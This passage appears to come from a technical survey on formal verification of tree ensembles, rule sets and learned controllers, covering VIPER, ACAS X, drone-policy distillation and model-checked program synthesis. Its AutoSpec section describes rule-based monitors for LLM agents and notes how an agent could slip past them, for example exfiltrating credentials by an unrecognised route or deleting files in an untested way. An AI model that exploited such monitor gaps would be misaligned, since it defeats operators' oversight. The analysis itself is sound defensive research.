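| Malware | 0.98, 0.88 | 0.78, 0.88 |
| Web spam | 0.94, 0.85 | 0.81, 0.82 |

The ranges appear because SILVA, the verifier for ordinary forests, couldn't settle every case within a second. In a longer test on the digits, SILVA took 14,448 seconds and failed on 190 images, while the new verifier took 129 seconds and failed on none. On digits and clothing, the large-spread forests are clearly the better choice if robustness matters. On web spam, they gain one percentage point of robustness and a faster proof but lose nine points of accuracy, which would be hard for a lender to justify in its own model.

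*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to boosting, where trees add scores instead of casting equal votes. During training, the algorithm rules out any threshold too close to one in an earlier tree. If each feature can change by up to k independently, the verifier picks the worst reachable leaf in each tree and adds up the scores, which takes linear time. If the total change is limited, attacks on different trees must share that limit. Some use little of it but change the score only slightly, while others use more and change the score a lot. Choosing the best combination is a form of the knapsack problem, and Calzavara and colleagues proved that verification is then NP-hard even for large-spread ensembles, though their algorithm is usually fast in practice.

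The large-spread condition helps only with small changes to the input. A property such as "the model never refuses an applicant with an income of 40 or more" must hold for every age and debt, and these can cross thresholds in many trees at once.

### Rule sets that vote

The same methods can check a rule set that decides by weighted vote, because we can rewrite each rule as a small tree that tests the rule's conditions. If any condition fails, the tree outputs 0. If they all hold, it outputs the rule's weight, positive to grant the loan and negative to refuse it. Dividing the total of the trees' outputs by the sum of the matching weights would not change its sign, so the verifier can skip that step. The verifier's model must also include what the system does when no rule matches.

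In the earlier example of three weighted rules, let m₁, m₂ and m₃ be 1 when the two granting rules and the refusing rule match, and 0 when they don't. The total is:

0.3m₁ + 0.4m₂ − 0.5m₃

This is negative only if the refusing rule matches and at least one of the granting rules doesn't. To prove that the system never refuses anyone in a given box, the verifier has to show that no input in the box produces that pattern of matches.

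A rule list with two possible decisions also fits this form if every rule outweighs all the later ones combined. For the loan list, R1 could have a weight of −4, R2 −2 and the default +1. The weights double with each extra rule, so a list of more than 24 rules would exceed the range in which 32-bit arithmetic represents whole numbers exactly.

XCS is harder to verify because it calculates a separate average reward for each action and compares the averages. Multiplying out the denominators of two averages produces a term for every pair of rules that recommend different actions. An integer program can represent each pair with one extra variable, but 500 rules for each of two actions would produce 250,000 pairs. XCSF and SupRB are harder still, because their rules contain formulas and the tree verifiers described here require a fixed number at each leaf.

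All the timings above come from trees, and the survey by Schönberner and colleagues describes no safety proofs for learning classifier systems. The tree results are still a rough guide, because the UCS populations described earlier have about as many rules as the 1,000 trees that Kantchelian and colleagues could analyze. But that analysis covered only small changes to one image at a time, and a question about all possible applicants could be far harder. For a set of 12 rules with interval conditions, a computer can check all 4,096 possible combinations of rules almost immediately. This is a more concrete benefit of short rule sets than their assumed advantage of being easier for people to understand.

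### Counting the failures

A verifier that stops at the first counterexample does not distinguish a model that fails on one unusual input from one that fails on almost all inputs. In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) count the failures instead. They study sensitivity, which means that changing chosen features while keeping the others fixed can shift the model's output by more than a set amount.

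Their tool, XCount, uses all the thresholds in the ensemble to divide the inputs into cells. The loan list has one threshold for age, two for income and one for debt, which gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 cells. Moving an applicant across the age of 25 changes the decision in these cases:

| Income | Debt 5 or less | Debt above 5 |
|---|---|---|
| below 20 | changes | same |
| 20 to below 40 | changes | changes |
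| 40 or more | same | same |

Each change involves one cell on either side of 25, so six of the 12 cells are sensitive to age.

Large ensembles have too many cells to list. XCount splits the problem by the possible changes in the chosen features, represents each part as a compact diagram, and uses random samples to avoid counting the same cell twice. In the experiments, the settings guaranteed an estimate within 10 per cent of the true count with at least 90 per cent probability. XCount finished 1,552 of 3,194 test cases within half an hour each, while the next best method finished 721. The ensembles had only 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6, and XCount finished fewer than half of the cases with more than 400 thresholds.

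Naik and colleagues used the counts to compare models trained on census data with different complexity penalties. Stronger penalties generally reduced the number of sensitive cells with almost no loss of accuracy. A yes-or-no check would not show this improvement if every model still had at least one sensitive cell.

The counts are easy to misread, however, because a cell can be any size. If the loan list contained a useless extra test at an income of 60, it would have 16 cells, of which six would still be sensitive. The sensitive share would fall from 50 to 37.5 per cent, although no decision would change. The same problem could affect a check that Naik and colleagues suggest, in which a regulator uses XCount to confirm that a credit model is sensitive on at most 1 per cent of the input space. For this reason, they used the same grid for all the models in their comparison. Zhao and colleagues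 avoid the problem by calculating upper and lower bounds on the proportion of inputs affected. This still isn't the proportion of applicants affected, because applicants may be concentrated in a small part of the input space.

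## Can a controller be proved safe when its actions change what it sees next?

A controller's actions change its next input because they move the cart, heat the room or turn the aircraft, whereas refusing one loan doesn't change the next applicant's income. Checking a controller's decisions one at a time is therefore not enough. A series of decisions that each look reasonable can end in a crash, and a bad decision is harmless if the controller never reaches the state where it would make it. A safety proof has to cover the controller and its environment together, and it applies to the real system only as far as the model of the environment is accurate.

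### Reachable states and invariants

Suppose a thermostat reads the temperature at regular intervals. If the reading is below 20 degrees, it heats the room and the temperature rises by 2 degrees before the next reading. Otherwise the heating is off and the temperature falls by 1 degree. If the first reading is 21, the readings cycle through 21, 20 and 19, which are the only reachable states.

Most systems have far too many reachable states to list, so a proof can instead use an invariant, a set of states that the system cannot leave. To prove safety, the invariant must contain every starting state and no unsafe state. The table shows what happens to temperatures between 18 and 23, first in a sealed room and then in a room where draughts or sunshine can shift each reading by up to 1 degree either way.

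| Temperature now | Next reading, no disturbance | Next reading, with disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| 18 to below 20 | 20 to below 22 | 19 to below 23 |
| 20 to 22 | 19 to 21 | 18 to 22 |
| above 22 to below 23 | above 21 to below 22 | above 20 to below 23 |

Without the disturbance, every temperature from 18 to 22 degrees leads to another in that range at the next step, so a room that starts in the range stays there forever. Checking a single step proves this for any number of steps. With the disturbance, the proof fails because 19.5 can become 22.5. However, every temperature of at least 18 but below 23 still leads to another in that wider range. The thermostat is therefore safe if the limit is 23 degrees and unsafe if it is 22.

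A true property can also fail the one-step check. In the sealed room, a thermostat that starts at 21 never exceeds 21. But "21 or below" is not an invariant, since 19.5 is in that set and rises to 21.5. The proof needs the smaller set of 19, 20 and 21, which excludes 19.5. Finding a suitable invariant is often the hard part of the proof.

### VIPER: training a tree that a solver can check

Neural networks often learn good control policies, but proofs about them are slow or infeasible. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which distils a trained network into a decision tree. Simply copying the network's behaviour on its own runs would leave a gap. After one small mistake, the tree may reach states that the network never visited, and it has no examples of what to do there. VIPER avoids this by working in rounds:

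1. Run the current policy and record the states it visits. The first round uses the network, and later rounds use the latest tree.
2. Label each state with the action the network would choose.
3. Give each state a weight according to how much a mistake there could cost.
4. Draw a training sample in proportion to these weights and fit an ordinary greedy tree to it.
5. After the last round, keep the best of the trees.

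The weight of a state s is:

V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

V(s) is the total future reward the network predicts from state s, and Q(s, a) is the total if it first takes action a and then continues as usual. Suppose a balancing pole is upright, and the network predicts a reward of 200 after the best push and 199 after the worst. The weight is the difference, 1. If the pole is about to fall, the right push might still earn 150 and the wrong one nothing, so the weight is 150. The tree can then use its tests on the states where errors matter most.

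The weights make the trees much smaller. On the video game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, while a similar method without the weights needed 7,967. Bastani and colleagues could not prove that the 769-node tree never loses, because they had no equations for how the game moves from one state to the next. So they wrote a toy version in which a ball bounces off three walls and the player's paddle guards the fourth side.

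In the toy game, VIPER produced a 31-node tree that, like the network, played perfectly in tests. To prove that the tree never loses, Bastani and colleagues used an invariant that the ball may violate temporarily. Whenever the ball starts in the upper half of the screen, it must return there within 40 steps. The same claim then applies from its new position, so the ball keeps returning for as long as the game lasts. The ball's movement and the tree's choices are both piecewise linear, so the researchers could write the claim as a formula and give it to an SMT solver.

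The solver found a counterexample. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can move back and forth and miss it. Bastani and colleagues found that either of two changes repairs this. One adds a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in this situation, and the other lengthens the paddle from 8 units to 9. The solver proved that the controller never loses with either repair. Each check took under five seconds. Because the tree is readable, a person could trace the failure to a region of it and correct the problem without retraining.

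The proof for cart-pole, a pole-balancing task also used in EVOTER's experiments, was much weaker. A tree with one test and two leaves kept the pole up in every trial. The solver proved that the pole stays near upright, but only for the first ten steps, from starting values within 0.05 of zero, and under a linear approximation of the physics.

Bastani and colleagues also tried to prove stability, meaning that the system settles at its target position. Neither the tree nor the network was stable, because the reward only required the pole not to fall. So they trained a different tree, with a small formula at each leaf, to imitate a conventional controller designed for stability. Using a more accurate approximation of the physics, they proved this tree stable for states within 0.03 of the target.

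### The gap between the tree and the network

VIPER's proofs cover the tree and the model of the environment, but not the network from which the tree learned. In toy Pong, the tree's counterexample did not affect the network, but Bastani and colleagues note that they could not tell whether the network had others. Trees can also be safe when the network they imitate is not. Jain and colleagues trained tree ensembles to imitate a network that steers a small robot. The network could drive the robot into a wall, but the ensembles turned away at the last step and were provably safe. Jain and colleagues call this a coincidence, since nothing in the training rewarded the trees for behaving differently from the network.

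This gap matters if the network stays in control. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) tried to use trees as evidence about networks that steered teams of simulated drones. In the main experiment, five drones moved around a 20-by-20 grid, exchanged short messages and tried to capture three targets within 200 steps. They distilled each drone's network into a tree of about 1,800 tests, which agreed with the network on 97.9 per cent of decisions. Farooq and Iqbal then used PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities, to examine 18 requirements.

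The trees met 16 of the requirements, including all five for safety. The estimated probability of a collision during a run was 0.3 per cent, below the limit of 1 per cent. The drones captured all three targets in 43.8 per cent of runs, short of the required 50 per cent, and divided up their roles less often than required.

An agreement rate of 97.9 per cent between the tree and the network guarantees almost nothing over a long run. They disagree on 2.1 per cent of decisions, or about four in 200 steps, and in the worst case each disagreement could cause a collision. Farooq and Iqbal's bound on the network's collision probability is therefore 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2. As they acknowledge, this bound is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1.

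They therefore simulated the networks 10,000 times and found collisions in 0.2 per cent of runs. Only 7 per cent of the disagreements occurred when a drone was close to another, which helps explain why the collision rates were similar. This evidence is useful, but it comes from testing the networks directly, which could have been done without the trees.

Even the result for the trees is an estimate rather than a proof. PRISM checks two drones at a time, and the model replaces the others with random behaviour estimated from 1,000 sample runs. Farooq and Iqbal add up the collision probabilities for all pairs, which gives a valid upper limit if the figure for each pair is correct. For seven drones, the 21 pairs add up to 0.41 per cent. Allowing for an error of 0.08 percentage points per pair, as Farooq and Iqbal do, adds 1.68 points and raises the total to 2.09 per cent, although they say it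 would still be well below 1 per cent. They do not claim that their limits are provably conservative. They suggest replacing each estimated probability with a range, which they expect would raise the figure for five drones to about 0.8 per cent.

### Why no method works for every controller

Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023) proved in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* that the general problem is undecidable. No algorithm can determine, for every system controlled by a decision tree, whether the system will reach its goal without first entering a forbidden state when it has no time limit for reaching the goal. This is true even in simple environments where each action only adds fixed amounts to the state variables.

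The proof turns a computer program into a controller. Two state variables serve as the program's counters, and a third holds the number of the current instruction. The tree tests the third variable to find the instruction. The action at the leaf then adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1 or leaves it alone, and moves on to the next instruction. This controller reaches its goal exactly when the program stops. No algorithm can tell for every program whether it will stop, so none can tell for every controller whether it will reach its goal.

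With a limit on the number of steps, the problem for these simple environments becomes decidable but PSPACE-complete. An algorithm can solve it using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but the problem is at least as hard as every other problem that can be solved this way. All known algorithms for PSPACE-complete problems can take exponential time. These results concern the worst case, however, and many controllers are much easier to verify, such as the thermostat, which two lines of arithmetic verified for any number of steps.

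### Following sets of states

Schilling and colleagues' own method follows whole sets of states instead of single runs:

1. Start with the set of all possible starting states.
2. Pass the set through the tree, and split it wherever a threshold cuts through it.
3. Calculate where each piece can go under its action until the next decision.
4. Repeat with the new sets, and stop when the time limit is reached or no new states appear.

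For the thermostat in the sealed room, the method would split the range from 18 to 22 at 20. The lower piece moves to the range from 20 to below 22, and the upper piece to the range from 19 to 21. Both lie within the original range, so no new states can appear and the proof holds forever. The method can therefore find an invariant without anyone suggesting one.

With realistic physics, the program usually cannot calculate the sets exactly, so it encloses them in slightly larger ones. If the enclosures avoid the forbidden region, the real system does too. But the excess can build up from step to step, and a safe controller may then fail the check. The enclosures also cover the time between decisions. Bastani and colleagues' formulas describe the system only at separate moments, so a drone that left its safe corridor and returned between two of those moments would pass.

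In the largest experiment, a tree with 177 nodes steers a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, along a planned path for 30 decisions. Schilling and colleagues trained it on 500 examples from a network that other researchers had already verified. Verifying the network had required splitting the small starting area into 16 parts, each of which took between 10 and 59 minutes. The tree needed no such split, and the whole check took a few minutes at most. (Schilling and colleagues give its duration as both 84 seconds and 6.5 minutes.)

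They also proved, using the full nonlinear equations, that a five-node tree for cart-pole keeps the pole nearly upright forever. This is a big improvement on the VIPER paper's proof, which covered only ten steps of approximate dynamics. The proof that no new states appear covers only the pole's angle and how fast it is turning, because the tree tests nothing else. It does not limit the cart's position, so the cart could still run off the end of a real track. The method also failed in a first attempt at a harder version of the task, where the pole starts by hanging down.

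According to Schilling and colleagues, how hard a tree is to verify depends less on its size than on how many times a set straddles a threshold, because each split can create more sets and larger enclosures. Their program accepts tests that compare one feature with a constant, so it should also work for rule lists with interval conditions once they are converted to trees.

### Grouping states that behave alike

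Tree ensembles are harder to follow in this way because many trees contribute to each action. Jain and colleagues use predicate abstraction, which groups states that meet the same conditions from a fixed list. For each pair of groups, the ensemble solver Veritas checks whether the policy can lead from some state in the first to some state in the second. If no chain of these moves leads from a starting group to an unsafe one, the policy is safe.

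Groups that are too broad cause false alarms. Suppose the method groups temperatures only by whether they are above 21. The group "21 or below" then contains both the starting temperature of 21 and 19.5, which rises to 21.5. So the method finds a possible move to the unsafe group, although a thermostat that starts at 21 never reaches 19.5. The method then has to add questions that separate 21 from 19.5, such as whether the temperature is exactly 19, 20 or 21, and try again.

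Jain and colleagues tested the method on stacking blocks, delivering packages, steering the robot, and a storage problem based on an application at Airbus. They trained ensembles of 5 to 30 trees to imitate neural networks and limited each verification run to 12 hours. Some ensembles were proved safe within seconds, while verification of the network they imitated was still unfinished after 12 hours. The ensembles usually performed about as well as the networks, though sometimes not on the Airbus problem. The method did better than nuXmv, an established general-purpose model checker, on about half of the tasks.

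Jain and colleagues had already discarded policies that were unsafe in simulation, so their results do not show how often a newly trained ensemble is safe. The robot proofs also depend on a simplified model that allows a wider range of sensor readings than the robot could receive. A proof of safety in this model also holds for the readings the robot could receive, but a path to a collision in the model might be impossible in practice.

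### Searching for the best small tree

If a small tree is enough, a program can also search for it directly, without a network to imitate. *In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2025) considers every tree up to a chosen size whose thresholds come from a fixed grid. The program runs the trees in a simulator and keeps the one that reaches the goal in the fewest steps or, for balancing tasks, lasts the longest. It does not need the simulator's equations.

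The search is feasible because many trees behave identically. Suppose the thermostat starts at 21 and turns the heating off at 19.5 degrees or more. The readings are again 21, 20 and 19, and the lowest reading that passes the test is 20. A threshold of 20 would produce the same run, so the program can skip it and try 20.5. For cart-pole trees with at most two levels of tests, skipping such thresholds reduced the number of simulated trees from 2.2 million to about 49,000 and the average time from 3.1 to 0.2 seconds. With three levels and 20 thresholds per feature, average search times ranged from about 5 to 7.5 minutes.

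The resulting tree is provably the best on the chosen grid, but only for the starting states used in the search and only if the simulator has no randomness. A tree that balances the pole for 10,000 steps from each of 100 starting states might still fail from a state between two of them. The search compares trees exhaustively on a finite list of tests, whereas the proof by Schilling and colleagues covers infinitely many starting states. The search could propose a small tree for the verifier to check, but the verifier would need the equations, which the search does not.

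### ACAS X: checking a table that an optimizer wrote

The most practical case is ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system developed by the US Federal Aviation Administration. It gives pilots advice such as "do not descend" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute". The advice comes from a table computed by an optimization algorithm. The designers modeled encounters between two aircraft as a random process, with a large penalty for a near collision and a small one for each alert, because alerts disrupt pilots. The algorithm then scored each possible piece of advice at every point on a grid of situations. In flight, the system interpolates between grid points and picks the advice with the best score.

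In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) report that this table has 29,212,664 interpolation regions, too many for standard verification methods to handle together with the movement of the aircraft. So they first worked out a safe region for each piece of advice, containing the positions and speeds from which following the advice always prevents a near collision. They then compared these regions with the table.

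A near collision occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Suppose an aircraft is flying level towards another at the same height, closing at 1,000 feet per second, and its pilot is told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. If the pilot reacts at once with the minimum acceleration in the model, a quarter of gravity, the aircraft needs about 5.6 seconds to gain 100 feet. The other aircraft must still be more than 500 feet away then, so the advice is safe only if the initial distance is more than about 6,050 feet. If the pilot flew level for 5 seconds before reacting, the required distance would increase by 5,000 feet. The full model is stricter because it also allows for the pilot moving the wrong way during the delay.

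Jeannin and colleagues used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that no near collision will occur as long as the system issues each piece of advice inside its safe region, however many times the advice changes. The safe region has the same role as the temperature range in the thermostat proof, since an aircraft that starts inside it and follows the advice never reaches an unsafe state. The theorem does not depend on the numbers in the table, so it still holds when the developers produce a new version.

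In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin and colleagues then compared the advice at the table's grid points with the safe regions. Some parts of the table were provably safe, but in others they found counterexamples, which are encounters where following the table's advice could lead to a near collision. The comparison would flag the climb in the example above if the table recommended it at a distance of 5,000 feet. They reported the results to the ACAS X developers, who were still working on the system.

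Such a counterexample does not prove that the aircraft would come too close, because the 2015 analysis requires advice to be safe even if the pilot follows it forever, whereas ACAS X can strengthen or reverse its advice a few seconds later. The 2016 paper therefore adds safe regions for advice that a later instruction can still correct. Some of the table's advice still conflicted with the theorem, and the new regions revealed unexpected behaviour that the stricter test had not isolated. In some encounters, no advice is safe because the aircraft are already too close to avoid each other.

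The proof makes the strong assumptions that the sensors are perfect, neither aircraft turns, and the other aircraft keeps a constant speed and direction, so it cannot react or have a collision-avoidance system of its own. The comparison also leaves out the corrections that ACAS X makes in flight, for example near the ground. A match at the grid points does not by itself prove that the interpolated advice between them is safe.

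Later work relaxed some of these limits. *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) models the encounter as a game in which the other pilot also makes decisions. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) reports that the original proof took hundreds of hours of human work, and describes a way to derive explicit formulas for the safe regions automatically. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) transfers the theorem's guarantee from one description of the safe region to another that is easier to calculate.

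A proof about the table does not cover a neural network that replaces it, which is the same problem as with distillation. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) examined networks that compress the table of an early version for unmanned aircraft. The method rounds the networks' inputs to a grid and tracks the reachable states of the aircraft and the networks together. If it cannot prove safety, it refines the grid until it finds either a proof or a failure that also occurs with unrounded inputs. It found failures, but it could prove the version with rounded inputs safe under stricter assumptions about the aircraft's speed.

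## Can safety be checked while the rules are still evolving?

If researchers verify a controller only after it is finished, a failed proof means repairing it or training another. If the search tests candidates on real equipment, an unsafe one may already have caused damage. Some researchers therefore check safety during the search. A model checker can reject unsafe candidates before they run, or score candidates by how close they come to meeting the specification. Researchers can also limit the search to changes that preserve properties already known to hold.

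### A gate before each trial

A spacecraft may have to change its control strategy after a component fails, without waiting for instructions from Earth. *How to Evolve Safe Control Strategies* (Greenwood and Song, 2002) proposes evolving the new strategy on board. It may be impossible to write a formula that predicts how well a strategy will work in unforeseen conditions, so the spacecraft has to test candidates on its own hardware, and a bad one could damage it. Greenwood and Song therefore run each candidate through a model checker first, and the spacecraft tries only those that pass.

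Each candidate is a finite-state machine, which has a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. The checker starts with the unsafe states, adds every state that can lead to one of them in a single step, and repeats this with the enlarged set until there are no new states to add. The candidate is safe if the final set contains none of the machine's starting states.

The earlier thermostat controls a sealed room that gains 2 degrees per step when heated and loses 1 otherwise. The room starts at 21 degrees and must never reach 23. A candidate that heats below 22 fails because it takes the room from 21 straight to 23. A candidate that heats below 20 passes because the room could reach 23 or more only from a temperature already above 23, and it starts at 21.

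The time this check takes grows only in proportion to the size of the machine and the length of the specification. But the paper is a two-page proposal without an experiment, and its guarantee is weaker than it sounds because whether a strategy causes damage also depends on the spacecraft. Greenwood and Song accept that checking a simplified model can't guarantee safety, but argue that their method avoids the problem because the evolved machine describes every detail of the strategy. The thermostat check relied on heating adding 2 degrees, which is a fact about the room, not the thermostat. If a faulty heater adds 4 degrees, the approved candidate takes the room from 19 to 23 degrees. A spacecraft that needs a new strategy because something has broken is especially likely to have an outdated model of itself.

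Greenwood and Song's gate also discards unsafe candidates immediately, without using the counterexample that a model checker can supply. This matters little if safe candidates are common, since the trials then show which ones perform best, but if they are rare, the search has no guidance in finding them.

### Partial correctness as fitness

Suppose a correct program requires ten right choices, each from eight options. There are 8¹⁰, or about a billion, possible programs. If the score is 1 for the correct program and 0 for all the others, selection can't guide the search until it finds the correct program by chance. If the score instead rises with every right choice, a search that changes one choice at a time and keeps the improvements needs about 230 attempts on average. Real programs are harder to search because their parts interact, but a graded score can still partly guide the search.

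Katz and Peled (2014), in *Synthesis of Parametric Programs using Genetic Programming and Model Checking*, often grade each property on four levels:

1. No run of the program satisfies it.
2. Some runs satisfy it and others don't.
3. A run can violate it only by avoiding, infinitely many times, a choice that could have led to success.
4. Every run satisfies it.

They tested this on mutual exclusion, a classic problem in which two processes share a resource and must never use it at the same time. Evolution produces the instructions that each process follows before and after using the resource, and the processes communicate through a few shared bits. A program that never lets either process use the resource would be safe, so the specification also requires that waiting processes eventually get their turn. Safety takes priority in the score, so a program that lets both processes in at once gets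 no credit for giving waiting processes their turn. The score also includes a small penalty for program length.

Each run started with 150 random programs and lasted up to 2,000 rounds, with 150 new programs per round. A run could require about 300,000 model checks, so each check has to be fast.

In one case, the search first found a program that prevented simultaneous use but could leave one process waiting forever. A mutation then added a line that set the third shared bit. No other instruction read that bit, so the line's only effect was to lower the score slightly through the length penalty. Another mutation made a waiting loop test the bit, and the program then met every requirement. The result resembles Dekker's algorithm, a classic solution to this problem. A search that removed useless code immediately would have lost the line before it became useful, and removing introns carries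 the same risk.

Katz and Peled then started from an existing algorithm and allowed new building blocks. The search found two solutions that are arguably simpler than Peterson's, another classic algorithm. A further search produced a solution similar to an algorithm by Kessels, in which a waiting process checks only its own bits. The model checker could cover every possible execution with two processes and a few bits, so it proved these programs correct for that case.

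The method can also repair programs. The α-core protocol, which coordinates joint actions among groups of processes, was in practical use and contained an error. Katz and Peled first evolved arrangements of processes until one made the protocol fail. They then evolved the protocol until it worked on that arrangement, and added any other arrangements that made a candidate fail to the tests. The repair changed one line, which had reduced a counter whenever it was above zero and now reduces it only if the sender of a message belongs to a particular set.

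The protocol must work for any number of processes, and no algorithm can verify this for every such program, so Katz and Peled accept a program once it has passed enough checks. Each check covers all runs of one arrangement, which makes it much stronger than an ordinary test, but the repaired protocol could still fail on an arrangement the search never tried.

### Changes that preserve a proof

Not every candidate needs to be checked from scratch if some changes can't do any harm. *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Gordon, 2000) identifies such changes for agents that keep adapting after deployment. Its example is a planetary mission with two rovers and a lander. Each one's plan is a finite-state machine that allows certain actions in each state and determines the next state from what the agents do.

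Gordon considers two kinds of property. An invariance property says that something must never happen, for example that a rover must never deliver samples while the lander is transmitting. A response property says that one event must eventually follow another, for example that the lander must eventually receive data after the far rover delivers some. For a single plan, the table shows what happens to a property that held before the change.

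| Change to the plan | Invariance | Response |
|---|---|---|
| delete a transition or narrow its condition | still holds | still holds |
| stay in the same state instead of moving on | still holds | may fail |
| add a transition or widen its condition | may fail | may fail |

The first row is the main positive result. Deleting a transition preserves the response property, even when the transition lies between an event and its required response, because deletion only removes sequences of actions from those the plan allows. The earlier proof covers every sequence that remains. However, a deletion can remove every sequence, and an empty plan satisfies any specification, so the agent needs a separate check that it can still do something.

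Adding a transition has no such guarantee, because it may permit a forbidden action. Staying in the same state is safe for invariance because it doesn't make any new action possible, but it can break a response property. Suppose action A used to move the agent to a state where it had to perform D. If A now leaves the agent where it is, the agent can repeat A forever and never perform D.

The second row also depends on all agents sharing one plan. If each agent adapts its own plan, the lander may stay in its transmitting state while the rovers move on, a combination of states that was impossible before. Deletion remains safe even when agents adapt their plans separately.

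Gordon's deletion result does not carry over to rule lists. As the clerk's deletion of R1 from the loan list showed, removing a rule passes its cases to later rules, which may decide differently. In a controller, deleting a rule could likewise trigger an action in a state where it was previously impossible. In a proof, deleting a rule from a list therefore counts as both a deletion and an addition.

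When a change might do harm, Gordon rechecks only what it affects. She tested this on three agents with 45 states each, or 91,125 (45³) joint states. After a condition was widened, fully rechecking an invariance property took about 0.2 seconds. Checking only the newly allowed actions took two millionths of a second and gave an exact answer.

For response properties, the full check took 2,870 seconds on average, while the quick test took about six millionths of a second, making it nearly half a billion times faster. The quick test never approves a harmful change, but half of its results on these plans were false alarms. Gordon argues that an agent can try other changes until one passes. That is reasonable if there are many alternatives, but the agent may reject the repair it needs. A more careful partial check gave no false alarms but still took 2,424 seconds.

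### Learning from counterexamples

Counterexample-guided synthesis uses the failures that Greenwood and Song discard. A synthesizer proposes a candidate that works on all the counterexamples collected so far, and a verifier looks for an input on which the candidate breaks the specification. If the verifier finds one, that input is added to the collection and the synthesizer tries again. If the verifier can show that no such input exists, the candidate is correct.

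Katz and Peled combine this idea with evolution in a version of their system that uses an SMT solver as the verifier. One task was to compute the average of two whole numbers, rounded down, without exceeding the largest number that fits in the computer's memory cell. The search passed through three programs:

1. Add the numbers and halve the sum. With 8-bit numbers, which go up to 255, 200 + 100 wraps round to 44, so the answer is 22 instead of 150.
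2. Halve each number first, then add. For 3 and 5 this gives 1 + 2 = 3 instead of 4, because each halving loses a remainder.
3. Add the bits that the numbers share to half of the bits in which they differ. For 3 and 5, which are 011 and 101 in binary, this gives 1 + 3 = 4.

The solver refuted the first program with large inputs and the second with two odd ones, then proved the third correct for every pair of inputs of the chosen width. The stored counterexamples speed up the search because running a candidate on a few of them is faster than calling the solver. This works well here because the programs have no loops and the specification is exact.

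### AutoSpec: evolving the rules that restrain AI agents

Language-model agents can run code, edit files and control robots, and operators often restrict them with safety rules written by experts. *AUTOSPEC* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses counterexamples to keep such rules up to date. The system learns from records of agents' actions, called traces, that people have labelled safe or unsafe. Each field has 16 to 24 ready-made yes-or-no tests, such as whether a command deletes files or a robot is near a hazard, and the rules combine these tests.

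In one example, the initial rule flags every network call, including those of nine safe package-manager scripts, so AutoSpec adds an exception for package managers. The rule also misses a script that sends out login credentials by a route the network test doesn't recognize. AutoSpec adds a second rule that flags anything that reads credentials and contacts an outside host.

AutoSpec uses inductive logic programming to choose the tests for such edits. This method searches for the smallest combination of tests that holds for the unsafe traces the rules missed but not for the safe ones they wrongly flagged. AutoSpec then tries edits based on these tests, scores each on the labelled traces, and keeps the best. It stops when it reaches a target score, when no edit improves the score, or after a set number of rounds. Without inductive logic programming, the score on code traces fell from 0.98 to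 0.20.

The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged traces that are unsafe) with recall (the share of unsafe traces that the rules flag). A perfect score is 1. Ma and colleagues used 191 traces of agents running code and 100 of simulated household robots. The last column comes from a separate experiment in which AutoSpec learned from 70 per cent of the traces and was tested on the other 30 per cent.

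| Traces | Expert rules | AutoSpec, main result | AutoSpec, new traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running code | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Household robots | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

The last column is the better estimate of future performance. Ma and colleagues describe the main results as a test on unseen traces, but the robot figures cover all 52 unsafe traces in the data and match the score on the traces used for learning. The code figures are also inconsistent, since the error counts imply 38 unsafe traces for the expert rules and 48 for AutoSpec. On new robot traces, the learned rules missed about one unsafe trace in nine, and one in five of their alarms was false. They still look much better than the expert rules, which missed two thirds of the unsafe robot traces.

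The code task may also have been easier than real use, because a language model generated the safe traces from prompts designed to avoid triggering the security tests that the rules are built from.

Ten practitioners rated AutoSpec's rules and the explanations of a language-model classifier on a scale from 1 to 5. The rules scored higher for ease of understanding (4.97 against 3.45), ease of improvement (4.83 against 2.73), and trust (4.80 against 2.77). However, the participants saw the correct label for each trace before giving their ratings, so the study did not test whether they could notice a wrong rule, which people often failed to do with the readable apartment-price models.

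Even a perfect score would not prove the rules safe, because AutoSpec's verifier only counts mistakes on the labelled traces, whereas the verifier in ordinary counterexample-guided synthesis covers every possible input. In another of the paper's examples, the rules miss deletions made with a particular Python function, so AutoSpec adds a rule for that function. An agent could still get past the rules by deleting files in another way that appears in no trace and that no test recognizes. The labels can also be wrong, in which case AutoSpec would learn to repeat the mistake.

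### Protocols checked in every possible run

*Learning Provably Correct Distributed Protocols Without Human Knowledge* (Hui, Lu et al., 2026) combines learning with a complete check, but only for small systems. A distributed protocol is a set of rules by which several computers reach a joint decision even if some crash. A neural network suggests which state a computer should move to next, and a tree search similar to that of the Go program AlphaGo Zero, rather than an evolutionary algorithm, explores the suggestions. A verifier then tries every combination of starting proposals with every pattern of lost messages that the permitted crashes could cause. Cases that fail go back into training.

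Combining parts of two correct protocols can produce an incorrect one, just as driving on the left and driving on the right are each safe but a mixture is not. The search therefore fixes one ambiguous choice at a time and backtracks if no correct protocol is possible with that choice.

One of the tasks was atomic commit, in which computers must either all carry out a transaction or all abort it. If any computer proposes aborting, they must abort. If all propose committing and no message goes missing, they must commit. The search found this protocol for at most one crash:

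1. Every computer broadcasts its proposal. A computer moves to state A if no message is missing and every proposal is to commit, and otherwise to state B.
2. Every computer broadcasts its state. A computer commits if every state it receives is A, and otherwise aborts.

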